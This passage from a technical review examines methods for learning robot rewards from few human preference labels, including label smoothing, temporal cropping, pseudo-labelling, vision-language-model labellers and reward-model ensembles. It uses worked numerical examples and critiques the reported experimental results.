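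The evidence that smoothing improves the reward itself is more limited. Bai and colleagues plotted the learned reward against the true reward over time on Cheetah Run and Window Open. With smoothing, the learned reward fluctuated less and stayed closer to the true reward. This is consistent with less overfitting, but comparing training and held-out loss would be a more direct test.

Online training also makes cause and effect hard to separate, because a better reward model changes the policy, and the policy produces the next clips for labelling. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids this by training reward models offline with different losses, including the preference loss with and without a regularisation term. It then freezes each model and trains a policy on that model's reward together with the environment's own reward. Differences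 between the policies therefore can't come from differences in the clips that raters judged.

### How much smoothing to use

Even ε = 0.01 noticeably improved results in Bai and colleagues' tests, while very large values made the policy worse. The best ε was smaller for tasks with many labels, such as Quadruped Walk and Sweep Into, than for Cheetah Run and Button Press, which had 100 labels each. Bai and colleagues conclude that more labels reduce overfitting, so less smoothing is needed.

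An earlier version of the work, *Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning via Aligned Experience Estimation* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), supports a different reading. It described the same combination of label smoothing and policy regularisation and reported that less smoothing worked better on harder tasks. The harder tasks also had more labels, so either factor could explain the pattern. The ablation doesn't separate the two, since removing smoothing lowered performance by 21.5 percentage points on Sweep Into with 4,000 labels and by 15.0 on Window Open with 100. Varying ε and the number of labels on a single task would separate them.

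Too much label smoothing biases the reward because it sets the same target margin for every pair, however different the clips are. Suppose a rater prefers A to B and B to C. With ε = 0.05, the target margin is about 2.9, and the model can meet it for both pairs by scoring A about 5.9 above C. If the rater then also prefers A to C, that pair has a target of 2.9 too, and the model can't meet all three. The best compromise has margins of about 2.3 for A over B, 2.3 for B over C and 4.6 for A over C, so a correct label that agrees with the others has shrunk every margin. Weight decay sets no target for individual pairs, so an obvious preference can keep a much larger margin than a close one.

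Choosing ε is also easier in simulation, where experimenters can try several values and compare the resulting policies using the true reward. Someone training a robot on a task without a reward formula can't do this.

### Training the reward through the action values

Liu, Bai and colleagues, in *Meta-Reward-Net* (2022), kept the standard loss and added a second test of the reward. A good reward should produce action values that agree with the rater's choices. The method checks this with two-level training, also called bi-level optimisation, which at regular intervals goes through these steps:

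1. The reward model scores a batch of steps from the replay buffer.
2. A copy of the action-value network takes one trial update using those scores.
3. The copy predicts the labelled comparisons. It uses the action value at the first step of each clip in place of the clip's summed reward.
4. The algorithm works out how a small change in the reward model would have altered the copy's prediction errors, and adjusts the reward model to reduce them.
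5. The real action-value network and the policy then train on the same batch with the updated rewards.

The fourth step works because the trial update depends on the reward scores, so the chain rule of calculus can trace the prediction errors back to the reward model's weights. Roughly, a step's score rises if a higher score there would have helped the copy predict the labels. So the labels can influence the reward for behaviour outside the labelled clips. But they are the same labels the standard loss uses, so this test can't replace a validation set. The action value at the first step is also only a rough substitute for the clip's total reward, because it estimates what the current policy would do next and ignores the rest of the clip.

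Liu and colleagues tested their method in ten trials on each of nine simulated tasks, with 100 to 10,000 labels from a scripted teacher. It outperformed earlier preference-based methods when labels were scarce. They also varied the number of labels from 100 to 2,000 on a walking task and a door-opening task. The method's advantage shrank as labels were added, as expected if it mainly makes up for missing feedback.

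The action values were only slightly more accurate than *PEBBLE*'s. Their mean squared error was 0.10, against 0.12 for *PEBBLE*, in walking and 0.48, against 0.52, in door opening. These differences are no larger than the spread between runs. Fengshuo Bai and Yaodong Yang co-wrote both *Meta-Reward-Net* and *STAR*, so the later comparison between the two methods isn't an independent test.

### What a bounded margin can't add

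Limiting the margin doesn't help the model identify which parts of a clip deserve credit. In the earlier robot arm example, a reward for raising the gripper and a reward for pressing the button can both reach the ideal margin of 2.9, so smoothing can't distinguish between them either.

A bounded margin also adds no information about behaviour unlike any in the labelled clips. Smoothing may make the network's guesses about such behaviour less extreme, and policy regularisation can keep the robot closer to actions it has already tried, but neither shows what a rater would think of a new movement. Bai and colleagues tested *STAR* only in simulation, mainly with compact measurements of the robot's state as input, and name camera images and physical robots as the next steps.

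## Can cropped clips and machine-made labels stand in for human ones?

A simulated robot run of a million steps contains 20,000 non-overlapping 50-step clips, which make about 200 million possible pairs, but a human rater may see only 100 of them. *SURF* tries to get more training examples in two ways. It crops the clips in each labelled pair to make many slightly different pairs with the same label, and it uses the reward model to label pairs that no rater has seen.

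Neither technique collects new judgments from the rater, so each depends on an assumption. Cropping assumes that a preference between two clips also holds for shorter pieces of them. Self-labelling assumes that the model is nearly always right when it is confident. Later methods instead take labels from a separate vision-language model, which adds outside knowledge.

### How temporal cropping works

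*SURF* starts from labelled clips of 60 steps. Each time a pair enters a training batch, the algorithm does the following:

1. It draws one length between 45 and 55 steps for both clips.
2. It draws a separate starting point for each clip, anywhere that leaves room for that length.
3. It cuts out the two pieces and gives them the rater's original label.

The two cropped clips in a comparison need to be the same length because the Bradley-Terry model compares the sums of their per-step rewards. If every step scores about 0.5, a 55-step clip scores about 5 points higher than a 45-step clip, whatever the robot does in them.

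A 50-step crop can start at 11 points in each clip, so one label covers 121 pairs of crops. Across all the allowed lengths, it covers 1,441 pairs. These pairs are far from independent, since any two crops of the same clip share at least 30 steps.

Cropping makes some chance patterns harder to fit. Suppose the arm is in an odd position in the first step of a preferred 60-step clip, and the network fits the label by giving that position a high score. Only one in 11 of the 50-step crops contains the first step. On the others, the high score doesn't help and the loss goes back to about 0.69, so training favours a difference that runs through more of the clip. But the middle 30 steps appear in every crop, so the network can still fit the label using an odd detail there.

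### When the label depends on the end of a clip

The assumption behind cropping can fail badly when a preference depends on a brief event. For example, two 50-step clips might show an arm reaching for a door handle. In the first, the arm pulls the door open in the last five steps, while in the second it stops at the handle. The rater prefers the first clip because the door opens.

A 40-step crop can start at any step from 1 to 11. It has to start at step 7 or later to reach step 46, where the door begins to move. Six of the 11 possible crops miss the opening entirely, and only one contains all five steps of it.

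In those six crops, both arms only reach for a handle, yet one is still labeled better. If the two movements were identical, no reward could predict that label better than chance. In practice they differ slightly, so the network can lower its loss by rewarding an irrelevant difference, such as a faster reach, and cropping then encourages the overfitting it was meant to prevent.

The result is less harmful if the second clip shows an arm at rest. The model then learns from the crops that reaching for the handle is good. That is reasonable guidance for a robot that is just starting to learn, but the model may overvalue an arm that reaches and never pulls.

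*SURF* crops 60-step clips to between 45 and 55 steps. If the door opens in the last five steps of a clip, one in six of the 55-step crops misses the opening, as do 11 in 16 of the 45-step crops. Averaged over the allowed lengths, about half the crops miss it.

Such cases are probably less common in the benchmarks than this example suggests. A door that opens early in a clip stays open, so later crops still show the result. Meta-World's hand-written rewards also give credit for partial progress, such as moving towards the handle, so a scripted teacher would often give the crop the same label as the full clip. A person who cares only whether the door opened might label the two differently. Experimenters could measure the error rate by having the scripted teacher label the crops too.

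Park and colleagues tried four crop ranges on the simulated walker with 100 comparisons, letting clip length vary by up to 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps in either direction. Every range improved on *PEBBLE*, though 20 did slightly worse than 10. One part of a walking clip looks much like another, so this test is unlikely to reveal the door problem. Cropping also helped on Meta-World's window-opening and hammering tasks, which are better evidence because they have a one-off outcome.

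### How the model labels its own data

The second technique, pseudo-labelling, comes from image classification, where it can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. *SURF* adapts it as follows:

1. After each labelling session, the algorithm draws random unjudged pairs from the replay buffer. It draws 100 times as many as the rater has judged, or ten times as many if the total budget is 1,000 comparisons or more.
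2. For each update of the reward model, it takes four unjudged pairs for every labelled one.
3. The reward model predicts which clip of each unjudged pair a rater would prefer. If the predicted probability is above a threshold, the prediction becomes the pair's label. Otherwise the algorithm ignores the pair for this update.
4. It crops all the pairs.
5. It adds the loss on the pseudo-labelled pairs to the loss on the rater's pairs, with equal weight, and adjusts the network to lower the total.

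The threshold was 0.999 for Window Open, Sweep Into and the cheetah, and 0.99 for the other tasks. To meet it, a pair needs a difference in summed reward of 6.9 at the 0.999 threshold or 4.6 at 0.99.

A pseudo-label only repeats what the network already predicts, so it isn't obvious why training on it should help. When the network's confidence in the label just passes a threshold of 0.99, the slope of the loss is only −0.01, compared with −0.27 for a human label that the network predicts with a probability of 0.73. A single pseudo-label on an uncropped pair therefore hardly changes the network.

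Cropping increases a machine-made label's effect on training, because the model predicts the label from the full clips and then trains on the cropped ones. Suppose the full pair has a margin of 5, all of it from the last ten steps of the winning clip. A crop without those steps has a margin of 0, where the slope of the loss is −0.5, about 75 times as steep as on the full pair. The update raises the scores of the earlier steps, so the network learns to recognise a good outcome from the behaviour that leads up to it. This extends the rater's judgement to steps that no label singled out if the prediction was right, but spreads the error to them if it was wrong.

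### *SURF*'s own results

Park and colleagues added both techniques to *PEBBLE* and tested them on six Meta-World tasks and three Control Suite tasks, with five runs each and a scripted teacher that made no mistakes. Given the same number of labels, *SURF* beat *PEBBLE* throughout. On four of the six Meta-World tasks, it matched a policy trained on the true reward.

The most striking saving was on Window Open, which took 400 comparisons against *PEBBLE*'s 2,500. *PEBBLE* was far behind with only 400, but the 2,500 figure comes from its original publication rather than a new run, so the sixfold saving compares results from two sets of experiments.

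In an ablation on the walker with 100 comparisons, pseudo-labelling alone clearly improved on *PEBBLE*, cropping alone also helped, and the combination did best. The ranking was the same on Window Open with 400 comparisons and on the hammering task with 10,000. On the walker, *SURF* did better than *PEBBLE* at every budget tested from 50 to 400 comparisons. The gains were largest at 50 and 100, as one would expect of a method that makes up for missing labels.

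Further tests on the walker, again with 100 comparisons, varied the settings and replaced cropping with other ways of altering the clips.

| What varied | Values | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold | 0.95, 0.97, 0.99, 0.999 | Similar, except that 0.95 was worse |
| Unjudged pairs per labelled pair | 1, 2, 4, 7 | Similar, with a slight drop at 7 |
| Weight of the pseudo-label loss | 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2 | Mattered more than the other two settings |
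| Scaling the states instead of cropping | Random factor of 0.8 to 1.2 | Better than *PEBBLE*, worse than cropping |
| Adding noise to the states instead of cropping | Standard normal noise | Worse than *PEBBLE* |

Cropping probably works better than adding noise because it doesn't alter the recorded states. Random noise can change a robot's measurements so that they describe a posture the robot never takes, and the network then has to fit the rater's label to that posture. Combining cropping with scaling or noise brought no further gain.

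Park and colleagues suspect that the drop at seven unjudged pairs comes from overfitting to the unjudged data. If so, pseudo-labels can replace one kind of overfitting with another, in which the network overfits to its own predictions.

*SURF* also worked with camera images instead of measurements of the robot's state. With 200 comparisons, the walker did about as well as one trained on the true reward. For this test, the researchers cropped the clips less and reduced the weight of the pseudo-labels to a tenth on the walker and the four-legged robot, so the best settings seem to depend on the kind of input.

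### Why an overfitted model filters badly

A confidence threshold removes errors only if wrong predictions tend to be less confident than right ones, which may not be true of an overfitted network. Passing the 0.99 threshold takes a margin of 4.6 over 50 steps, an average difference of only 0.09 per step in the network's scores.

Suppose the reward model for the earlier button-pressing robot arm has wrongly learned to give 0.5 points for every step with the gripper raised and nothing for pressing the button. In one unjudged clip, the gripper hovers for 20 steps and scores 10. In another, the arm raises the gripper for eight steps, then presses the button, and scores 4. The 6-point margin gives a predicted probability of 0.998 that hovering is better. The pair therefore passes the 0.99 threshold with the wrong label, and training on it pushes that probability even higher.

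The policy can make this worse. As it learns to hover, the replay buffer fills with hovering, so later batches of unjudged pairs contain more clips that the model gets wrong. A human label on such a pair would have a loss of 6.0 and strongly correct the model. But *SURF* sends the rater pairs on which its three networks disagree, so it is unlikely to choose this pair if all three have made the same mistake.

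The algorithm limits the damage by recomputing the pseudo-labels at each update instead of storing them, so they change as soon as new human labels change the model. The mistake is permanent only if no rater ever judges a clip that exposes it.

The poor result with a threshold of 0.95 fits this objection, since a lower threshold lets in more doubtful labels, but it doesn't show how many labels were wrong at 0.99 or 0.999. In simulation, every pseudo-label could be checked against the scripted teacher, which would give the number of wrong labels for each task.

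The threshold also conflicts with label smoothing. With *STAR*'s usual setting, smoothing pulls predictions towards 0.95, so few pairs would pass a threshold of 0.99. Anyone who combines the two has to lower the threshold and retest it, because a prediction of 0.95 indicates a different level of confidence with smoothing than without.

### A less favourable rerun

When Bai and colleagues ran *SURF* as a baseline for *STAR*, *SURF* averaged 0.430, below the 0.531 of *PEBBLE*, the method it builds on. *SURF* scored lower than *PEBBLE* on both benchmarks, with 0.550 on the Control Suite and 0.309 on Meta-World.

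Bai and colleagues don't explain the low score. They used 100 comparisons on Window Open, while the original *SURF* experiments used 400, and a reward model trained on so few labels may produce too many wrong pseudo-labels. But too few labels can't be the full explanation, because *SURF* had its largest gains on the walker with 50 and 100 comparisons, and the rerun used 200 there.

The timing of the labels may matter more. Bai and colleagues list one labelling session every 5,000 steps, compared with every 20,000 or 30,000 in the original locomotion experiments. With sessions of the same size, the label budget would run out four to six times sooner, when the robot still moves badly. This would also hurt *PEBBLE*, but *SURF* would in addition use those early labels to generate thousands of pseudo-labels for later behaviour.

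The settings could also explain the gap. Bai and colleagues used the public implementation and gave all methods the same network architecture, learning rate and batch size, which is fair, but those values may not suit every method. Bai and colleagues don't list the threshold or crop lengths they used for *SURF*, and the original experiments used different thresholds for different tasks. Researchers also usually know how to tune their own method better than someone else's, which would favour *SURF* in the first comparison and *STAR* in the second. With five runs per task, chance may account for some of the gap too.

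Together, the two sets of results suggest that *SURF* can save many labels but can also do harm if its settings are wrong. Finding the right settings is a practical problem because it requires a true reward to compare policies with, and a real task doesn't have one.

### Adding disagreement as a second filter

If a single model's confidence is a poor guide, a natural step is to check whether several models agree. Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *LEASE*, did this for offline learning. They are a different team from the one behind *Meta-Reward-Net*. Their method works in four stages:

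1. It trains a transition model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action, on the recorded data.
2. It lets the current policy act inside this model and pairs up the resulting imaginary clips.
3. Three reward models, trained on 100 labelled comparisons, predict the preferred clip of each pair. The method keeps the pair only if the average probability is above 0.85 or 0.95, depending on the task, and the standard deviation between the three predictions is below 0.05 or 0.08.
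4. It retrains the reward models on the labelled pairs and the retained ones.

The researchers measured the accuracy of the pseudo-labels on three simulated robot-hand tasks, with a confidence threshold of 0.95. Without any filter, 85.4% of the labels were correct. The confidence filter alone raised this to 86.0%, the disagreement filter alone lowered it to 85.1%, and both together raised it to 87.4%. In the text of the paper, the researchers claim larger improvements than these figures support.

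These numbers are the most direct evidence here for the objection to confidence filters. If they describe the labels that passed the filter, about one label in seven was wrong, even though the model estimated each label's chance of error at below one in 20. The second filter helped by only about 1.4 points, perhaps because three networks trained on the same 100 labels can easily make the same mistake.

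Filtering seems to have mattered more for the reward itself. On two locomotion datasets, Liu and colleagues compared learned and true rewards at 500 points that the models hadn't trained on. The model trained with unfiltered pseudo-labels gave predictions in a narrow range and was less accurate than the model trained on the 100 labels alone. The model trained with both filters followed the true reward more closely than either of these.

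The effect on the policy was smaller and less even. The table gives average scores for two standard offline learning algorithms, CQL and IQL, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is an expert. The labels came from people for the locomotion tasks and from the true reward for the hand tasks. The results for 2,000 labels come from an earlier study.

| Tasks | Algorithm | 2,000 labels | 100 labels | 100 labels with *LEASE* |
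|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion | CQL | 64.5 | 59.4 | 64.4 |
| Locomotion | IQL | 77.9 | 65.2 | 66.4 |
| Robot hand | CQL | 63.0 | 59.4 | 61.5 |
| Robot hand | IQL | 70.1 | 67.1 | 71.3 |

In the first row, *LEASE* appears to make up for 1,900 missing labels, though more than two-thirds of the gain comes from one of the six datasets. On that dataset, the score rose from 77.7 to 98.6, with a standard deviation of 18.1 over three runs. In the second row, *LEASE* recovers only about a tenth of the score lost from having fewer labels.

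The tasks may also be too easy to test the method properly. With 20 labels, *LEASE* scored 63.6 on locomotion with CQL and 68.6 on the hand tasks with IQL, close to its results with 100 labels. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the datasets' simple rewards, which a reward model can learn from a few labels.

They also prove an upper limit on the reward model's expected loss that quantifies the trade-off. One term, 3 · √(log(2/δ) / 2N), shrinks as the total number N of labelled and pseudo-labelled pairs grows, where δ is the accepted chance that the limit fails. Another term, η · Ω, is the share of wrong pseudo-labels multiplied by the largest possible loss for a pair. With δ = 0.05, going from 100 pairs to 10,000 lowers the first term from 0.41 to 0.04. If 12.6% of the pseudo-labels are wrong, as with both filters above, and the largest loss is 3, the second term adds 0.38 and cancels the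 gain. Limits of this kind are loose, so these figures illustrate the trade-off but don't predict experimental results.

A stricter threshold lowers the share of wrong labels but makes each remaining mistake more serious, so it may not reduce the second term. If the model gives the wrong clip a probability of 0.95, the loss on the correct answer is 3.0, compared with 6.9 at a probability of 0.999.

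### Labels from a vision-language model

All the pseudo-labels so far come from a model trained on the same few comparisons they are supposed to supplement. A vision-language model has instead learned from large collections of images and text, so its labels may be wrong because it misinterprets an image, but not because it has overfitted to the rater's 100 labels.

In *Preference VLM*, Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2025) compared pairs of clips using a model that measures how well an image matches a sentence. They scored every image in both clips against a task description such as "open a door with a revolving joint", and labelled the clip with the higher total as preferred. But on a recording of a perfect attempt, the scores only roughly followed the door's progress. The researchers therefore fine-tuned a small part of the model on some human preferences, and on predicting which action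 the robot took between two successive images.

Their method then compares each machine-made label with the reward model's prediction. It relies on the observation that networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise wrong labels, so a label with a low loss is probably right. Depending on the loss, it does one of three things:

- If the loss is low, it keeps the label.
- If the loss is very high, it reverses the label.
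- If the loss is in between, it treats the pair as uncertain and sends a random selection of such pairs to a person, as far as the budget allows.

Ghosh and colleagues report success rates at least comparable to those of earlier methods on simulated manipulation tasks, with up to half as many human labels. Reducing the number of human labels is a more modest aim than replacing people, and more plausible because people still judge the pairs that the two models can't resolve. But the middle option brings back the earlier problem, because the method reverses a correct label if the vision-language model is right and an overfitted reward model is confidently wrong.

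*SPEAR* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human rater with a large vision-language model, which judged which of two images showed more progress on a task and could abstain. Because each "clip" was a single image, the reward model didn't have to divide the credit for a label among 50 steps, but a single image can't show how the robot moved.

When asked directly to compare two images, the vision-language model tended to favour the one shown second, and it mixed up details of the two. The researchers reduced both errors by having it describe each image separately before comparing them. Collecting more labels wouldn't have solved this, because the errors were systematic and wouldn't average out.

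They then tested five vision-language models on pairs of images from recorded demonstrations. The further apart the two images were in the recording, the more easily the models distinguished them.

| Frames between the images | Abstained | Correct when it answered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 75.9% | 61.5% |
| 6 to 10 | 70.5% | 84.9% |
| 11 to 20 | 67.4% | 97.1% |
| 21 to 30 | 48.3% | 99.2% |
| 31 or more | 28.3% | 99.7% |

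Most of the errors occur when the two images look nearly the same, which makes them easier to avoid than an overfitted reward model's confident mistakes. A method can avoid most of them by choosing pairs that look different. However, the rows for larger gaps cover fewer tasks, and all the images come from demonstrations, so a robot's own clumsy attempts may be harder to judge.

*SPEAR* therefore trains a small network to predict how likely the vision-language model is to answer. It multiplies this probability by the expected information from the answer and asks about the pairs with the highest product. Wu and colleagues compared ways of choosing pairs on a drawer-opening task, using a simulated labeller with similar rates of abstention and error. The success rate was 14.0% with random pairs, 21.0% with pairs chosen by expected information alone, 69.7% with pairs chosen by probability of an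 answer alone, and 80.7% with pairs chosen by the product. The spread between runs was 13 to 24 points, so it is hard to tell whether the product works better than the probability alone.

With the real vision-language model, *SPEAR* needed fewer questions than random choice mostly because the model abstained less often. To reach 30% success on the drawer task, *SPEAR* needed 960 questions and random choice needed 1,640, but the numbers of usable labels left after removing abstentions were much closer, at 676 and 729. Each question took about 30 seconds of computing time, compared with the three to five seconds that Christiano and colleagues' contractors needed to judge a pair.

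*SPEAR* averaged 88.9% success across six Meta-World tasks, against 65.1% for an earlier method that queries a vision-language model about random pairs. *PEBBLE* reached only 51.4% with error-free labels from the true reward, so better labels can't explain *SPEAR*'s lead. Much of that lead probably comes from exploration. *SPEAR* first trains the policy on a rough reward program written by the vision-language model, and later mixes in random behaviour. Without these two additions, success on the drawer task fell from 88.3% to 24.8%.

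*SPEAR* also uses too many labels to count as a method for learning from few. It needs answers to 40 questions every 10,000 steps, or 4,000 in a run of a million steps. This is largely why it avoids the overfitting that a small set of labels can cause.

Wu and colleagues also trained a real robot arm from scratch, with a smaller vision-language model labeling all the comparisons. The policies converged after 720 comparisons for opening a drawer, 660 for opening a window and 500 for pushing a ball. The researchers report no success rates. Someone still had to put the object back by hand after every 50 steps, about 360 times for the drawer alone.

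## What do ensembles of reward models fix, and what do they miss?

*PEBBLE*, *SURF* and *STAR* each train three reward models instead of one. A network trained on a few labels must estimate the reward of behavior those labels don't cover. Its estimates depend partly on its random initial weights and the order of its training examples, so networks with different initial weights produce different estimates. Averaging them cancels some of the random errors, and disagreement between the models suggests where the labels leave the reward undetermined. An algorithm can then send the rater pairs on which the models disagree, or lower the policy's reward wherever they disagree. But disagreement can't reveal an error that all the models share.

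### An example with three reward models

The button-pressing robot arm now has three reward models. The table shows their scores for a single step of three kinds of behaviour: reaching for the button, swinging the arm about, and hovering over the button without pressing it. The rater approves of reaching and sees no value in the other two.

| Behaviour | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Standard deviation | Average minus standard deviation |
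|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| Swinging | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Hovering | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.70 |

The average reward over N models is r̄ = (r₁ + … + r_N) / N. Model 1 alone wrongly gives swinging a score 0.5 points higher than reaching, and averaging reduces this gap to 0.1.

Disagreement sampling works on pairs of clips. Each model predicts the probability P that the rater will prefer one clip to the other, and the algorithm picks the pairs with the largest variance,

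V = [(P₁ − P̄)² + … + (P_N − P̄)²] / N,

where P̄ is the mean prediction. For ten steps of swinging against ten steps of reaching, the predicted probabilities that swinging is better are 0.993, 0.982 and 0.002. Their variance is 0.216, close to the maximum of 0.222 for three models, so the rater sees this pair and the label corrects models 1 and 2.

A disagreement penalty changes the policy's reward to r̄ − λσ, where r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the models' scores and λ sets the penalty's strength. With λ = 1, reaching scores 0.42 and swinging only 0.18, so the policy no longer prefers swinging.

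None of these safeguards stops the policy from learning to hover. The average score for hovering is as wrong as each model's score, and the penalty is zero. The predictions for hovering against reaching are 0.95, 0.88 and 0.73, with a variance of only 0.009, so the rater is unlikely to see the pair.

### How much averaging cancels

Averaging works best when the models' errors are unrelated. If each model's error has variance v, and the errors of any two models have a correlation of ρ, the error of the average has variance

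v · [ρ + (1 − ρ) / N].

If each reward model's error has variance v, averaging three models with uncorrelated errors reduces the variance to a third of v. If the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.8, averaging three models only reduces it to 0.87v, and adding more models can't bring it below 0.8v.

How correlated the models' errors are depends on how the models differ. Christiano and colleagues trained each of their three models on a separate sample of the comparisons, drawn with replacement, so each model missed some comparisons and saw others more than once. They also rescaled each model's rewards before averaging, which stops a model with larger scores from dominating. Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, instead gave all three models the same labels, both in their own method and when they ran *PEBBLE*.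 Their models differed only in their initial weights and random training batches. Sharing the labels lets every model learn from all of them, which is valuable when there are only 100, but it probably makes the models' errors more alike.

Christiano and colleagues tested the ensemble's contribution on simulated robots, with 700 synthetic labels and five runs per version. One version kept the ensemble but chose pairs at random. Another used a single model, and its pairs were also random because measuring disagreement requires more than one model. Only the comparison between these two versions isolates the effect of averaging, because the full method also chooses pairs differently. The paper shows the results as learning curves and doesn't discuss how much the ensemble helped, except to note the tasks that disagreement sampling made worse.

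Zhou and Biyik (2026) later measured the effect of adding more models in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*. They trained ensembles of 5 to 150 reward models on 60 chosen comparisons and measured their log-likelihood on held-out ones. This is the cross-entropy loss with its sign reversed, so higher is better, and giving each option a probability of 0.5 scores −0.69. Five models scored −0.52, which corresponds to a typical probability of 0.60 for the rater's actual choice. Ensembles of 15 to 75 models did hardly any better, scoring between −0.54 and −0.46. The score rose to −0.31 with 100 models and fell back to −0.37 with 150. With only three runs per size, the improvement at 100 may be partly chance, and so many models would be impractical in most robot experiments anyway.

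Results from the earlier remedies also show that a lot of overfitting can remain after averaging. On a manipulation task with a few hundred labels, Park and colleagues report a success rate of about 50% for *PEBBLE* and nearly 100% for *SURF*, although both average an ensemble. Label smoothing also brought large gains in *STAR*'s ablation, where every version averaged three reward models. If averaging had already removed most of the overfitting, smoothing would presumably have added much less.

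### Choosing pairs by disagreement

The models can be uncertain about a pair because they lack information or because the two clips are about equally good. If all three models give each clip a 50% chance of being preferred, the rater may have no preference, in which case the label would be mostly noise. *PEBBLE*'s default rule, which favours predictions close to 50%, would pick this pair. Disagreement sampling would skip it, because the variance of the predictions is zero.

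Disagreement doesn't separate the two causes completely, however. *UBP2* (2026), a method that uses uncertainty to guide exploration, treats ordinary ensemble disagreement as a mixture of missing knowledge and randomness, and uses a different measure for its reward models. One way to separate them is to calculate how much information the rater's answer would provide about which model is right:

information gain = H(P̄) − [H(P₁) + … + H(P_N)] / N,

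where H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p) is the uncertainty, in bits, of an answer with probability p. The first term is the ensemble's total uncertainty about the answer, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain if we knew which model was right. Swinging against reaching has an information gain of 0.85 bits, compared with 0.05 for hovering against reaching and zero for the pair that all the models put at 0.5. Christiano and colleagues called their variance rule a crude approximation and would have preferred to choose pairs by the expected value of the answer.

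Even with a good measure, an algorithm can waste labels if it picks all of a session's pairs at once. If disagreement is highest for pairs that compare swinging with reaching, the ten highest-ranked pairs may all make that comparison, although the first answer would settle most of the question. Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, choose batches of pairs that are both informative and different from one another. Their rewards are weighted sums of a few given features, so uncertainty is much easier to measure than it is for a neural network.

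### Penalty or bonus

Researchers have used disagreement among the reward models in an ensemble both as a penalty and as a bonus. A penalty makes sense once the label budget has run out, because no further labels can show whether the behaviour the models disagree on is any good. While a rater is still available, a bonus may be better, because it steers the policy toward that behaviour so the rater can judge it.

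Some evidence for a penalty comes from language models. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes training five reward models and subtracting the variance of their scores, which significantly reduced the exploitation of reward errors. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026), a theoretical work, uses a more cautious rule that takes the lowest score of any model. In the robot arm example, this rule gives reaching 0.4, swinging 0.0 and hovering 0.7, so hovering still scores highest. *Why So Pessimistic?* (2022) applies the mean minus the standard deviation to ensembles of action-value networks in offline learning. It argues that the networks' independence matters, particularly whether each trains towards its own target or all share one.

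For robot manipulation, Liang and colleagues instead added a bonus, making the policy's reward r̄ + βσ. The weight β started at 0.05 and shrank throughout training. In the example, this initially raises the score for swinging from 0.60 to 0.62 and hardly changes the other two. The robot then swings more often, which gives the rater more chances to reject the swinging.

They added the bonus to *PEBBLE* on six Meta-World tasks, with five runs per task and a scripted teacher that made no mistakes. The table gives success rates and standard deviations for the smaller of the two label budgets on each task.

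| Task | Labels | *PEBBLE* | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door Close | 500 | 80% ± 40 | 100% ± 0 |
| Window Close | 500 | 86% ± 28 | 99% ± 2 |
| Door Open | 2,000 | 90% ± 20 | 100% ± 0 |
| Door Unlock | 2,500 | 64% ± 45 | 80% ± 40 |
| Drawer Open | 5,000 | 94% ± 8 | 99% ± 2 |
| Sweep Into | 5,000 | 80% ± 8 | 90% ± 14 |

The bonus helped on every task, but the differences are less certain than they look. Five runs give 80% ± 40 if four always succeed and one always fails, so the whole gain on Door Close may come from a single run. Also, none of the budgets was close to 100 labels.

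On Door Open, Liang and colleagues also compared the learned rewards with the true reward, using behaviour from a random policy. Rewards learned with the disagreement bonus were closer to the true reward, so the benefit wasn't limited to the policy's own exploration. Bonuses for visiting new or unpredictable states also helped *PEBBLE* learn faster, though less than the disagreement bonus did, so some of the disagreement bonus's benefit probably comes from showing the rater more varied behaviour. Using five or seven reward models instead of three made little difference.

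### Why the models agree on the same mistake

Starting the models from different initial weights can't add information that is missing from the labels. If the arm hovers over the button before every press in the labelled clips, all three models will tend to assign reward to hovering.

The tanh function that bounds each network's scores can also hide disagreement about behaviour far from the labelled clips. Suppose three networks have raw outputs of 3, 5 and 8 for an unfamiliar state. After tanh, their scores are 0.995, 0.9999 and 1.0000, with a standard deviation of about 0.002. The ensemble therefore appears almost certain of a near-maximum reward.

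Training can even push the models towards agreement. Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, trained simulated drones with a preference model that includes the ensemble's uncertainty:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ[(μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)].

Here μ is a clip's average summed reward, σ is its standard deviation across the ensemble, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the ratio into a probability. If clip A's μ is 1 point higher and the combined standard deviation is 0.5, the predicted probability is 0.98. With a standard deviation of 2, it is only 0.69.

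This makes predictions more cautious where the models disagree, but it also means that training can lower the loss on a correctly ordered pair by making the models more alike, even if they have learned nothing new. Merk and colleagues warn that the models can collapse to identical predictions. To counter this, they pull the average standard deviation per step towards 0.05, so the amount of disagreement partly reflects that target rather than missing labels. They also reset the model that did worst on the newest labels before each retraining.

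They added these parts one at a time, together with a random bonus that grows with disagreement. The table gives the best average reward during training for a drone flying continuous vertical loops and for the simulated walker, with 1,000 synthetic labels and three runs per version.

| Version | Drone | Walker |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the true reward | 432 ± 191 | 931 ± 12 |
| Standard preference learning | 239 ± 158 | 719 ± 9 |
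| Uncertainty in the loss added | 281 ± 187 | 778 ± 66 |
| Disagreement bonus added | 154 ± 174 | 829 ± 56 |
| Resetting added | 382 ± 81 | 815 ± 43 |

The bonus helped the walker but hurt the drone until the method included resetting. Merk and colleagues argue that resetting keeps the models different enough for their disagreement to be meaningful. But resetting also erases whatever a network has memorised, so it may have helped by reducing overfitting directly. The drone results also vary so much between runs that chance could explain much of the pattern.

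### Tracking uncertainty with a Kalman filter

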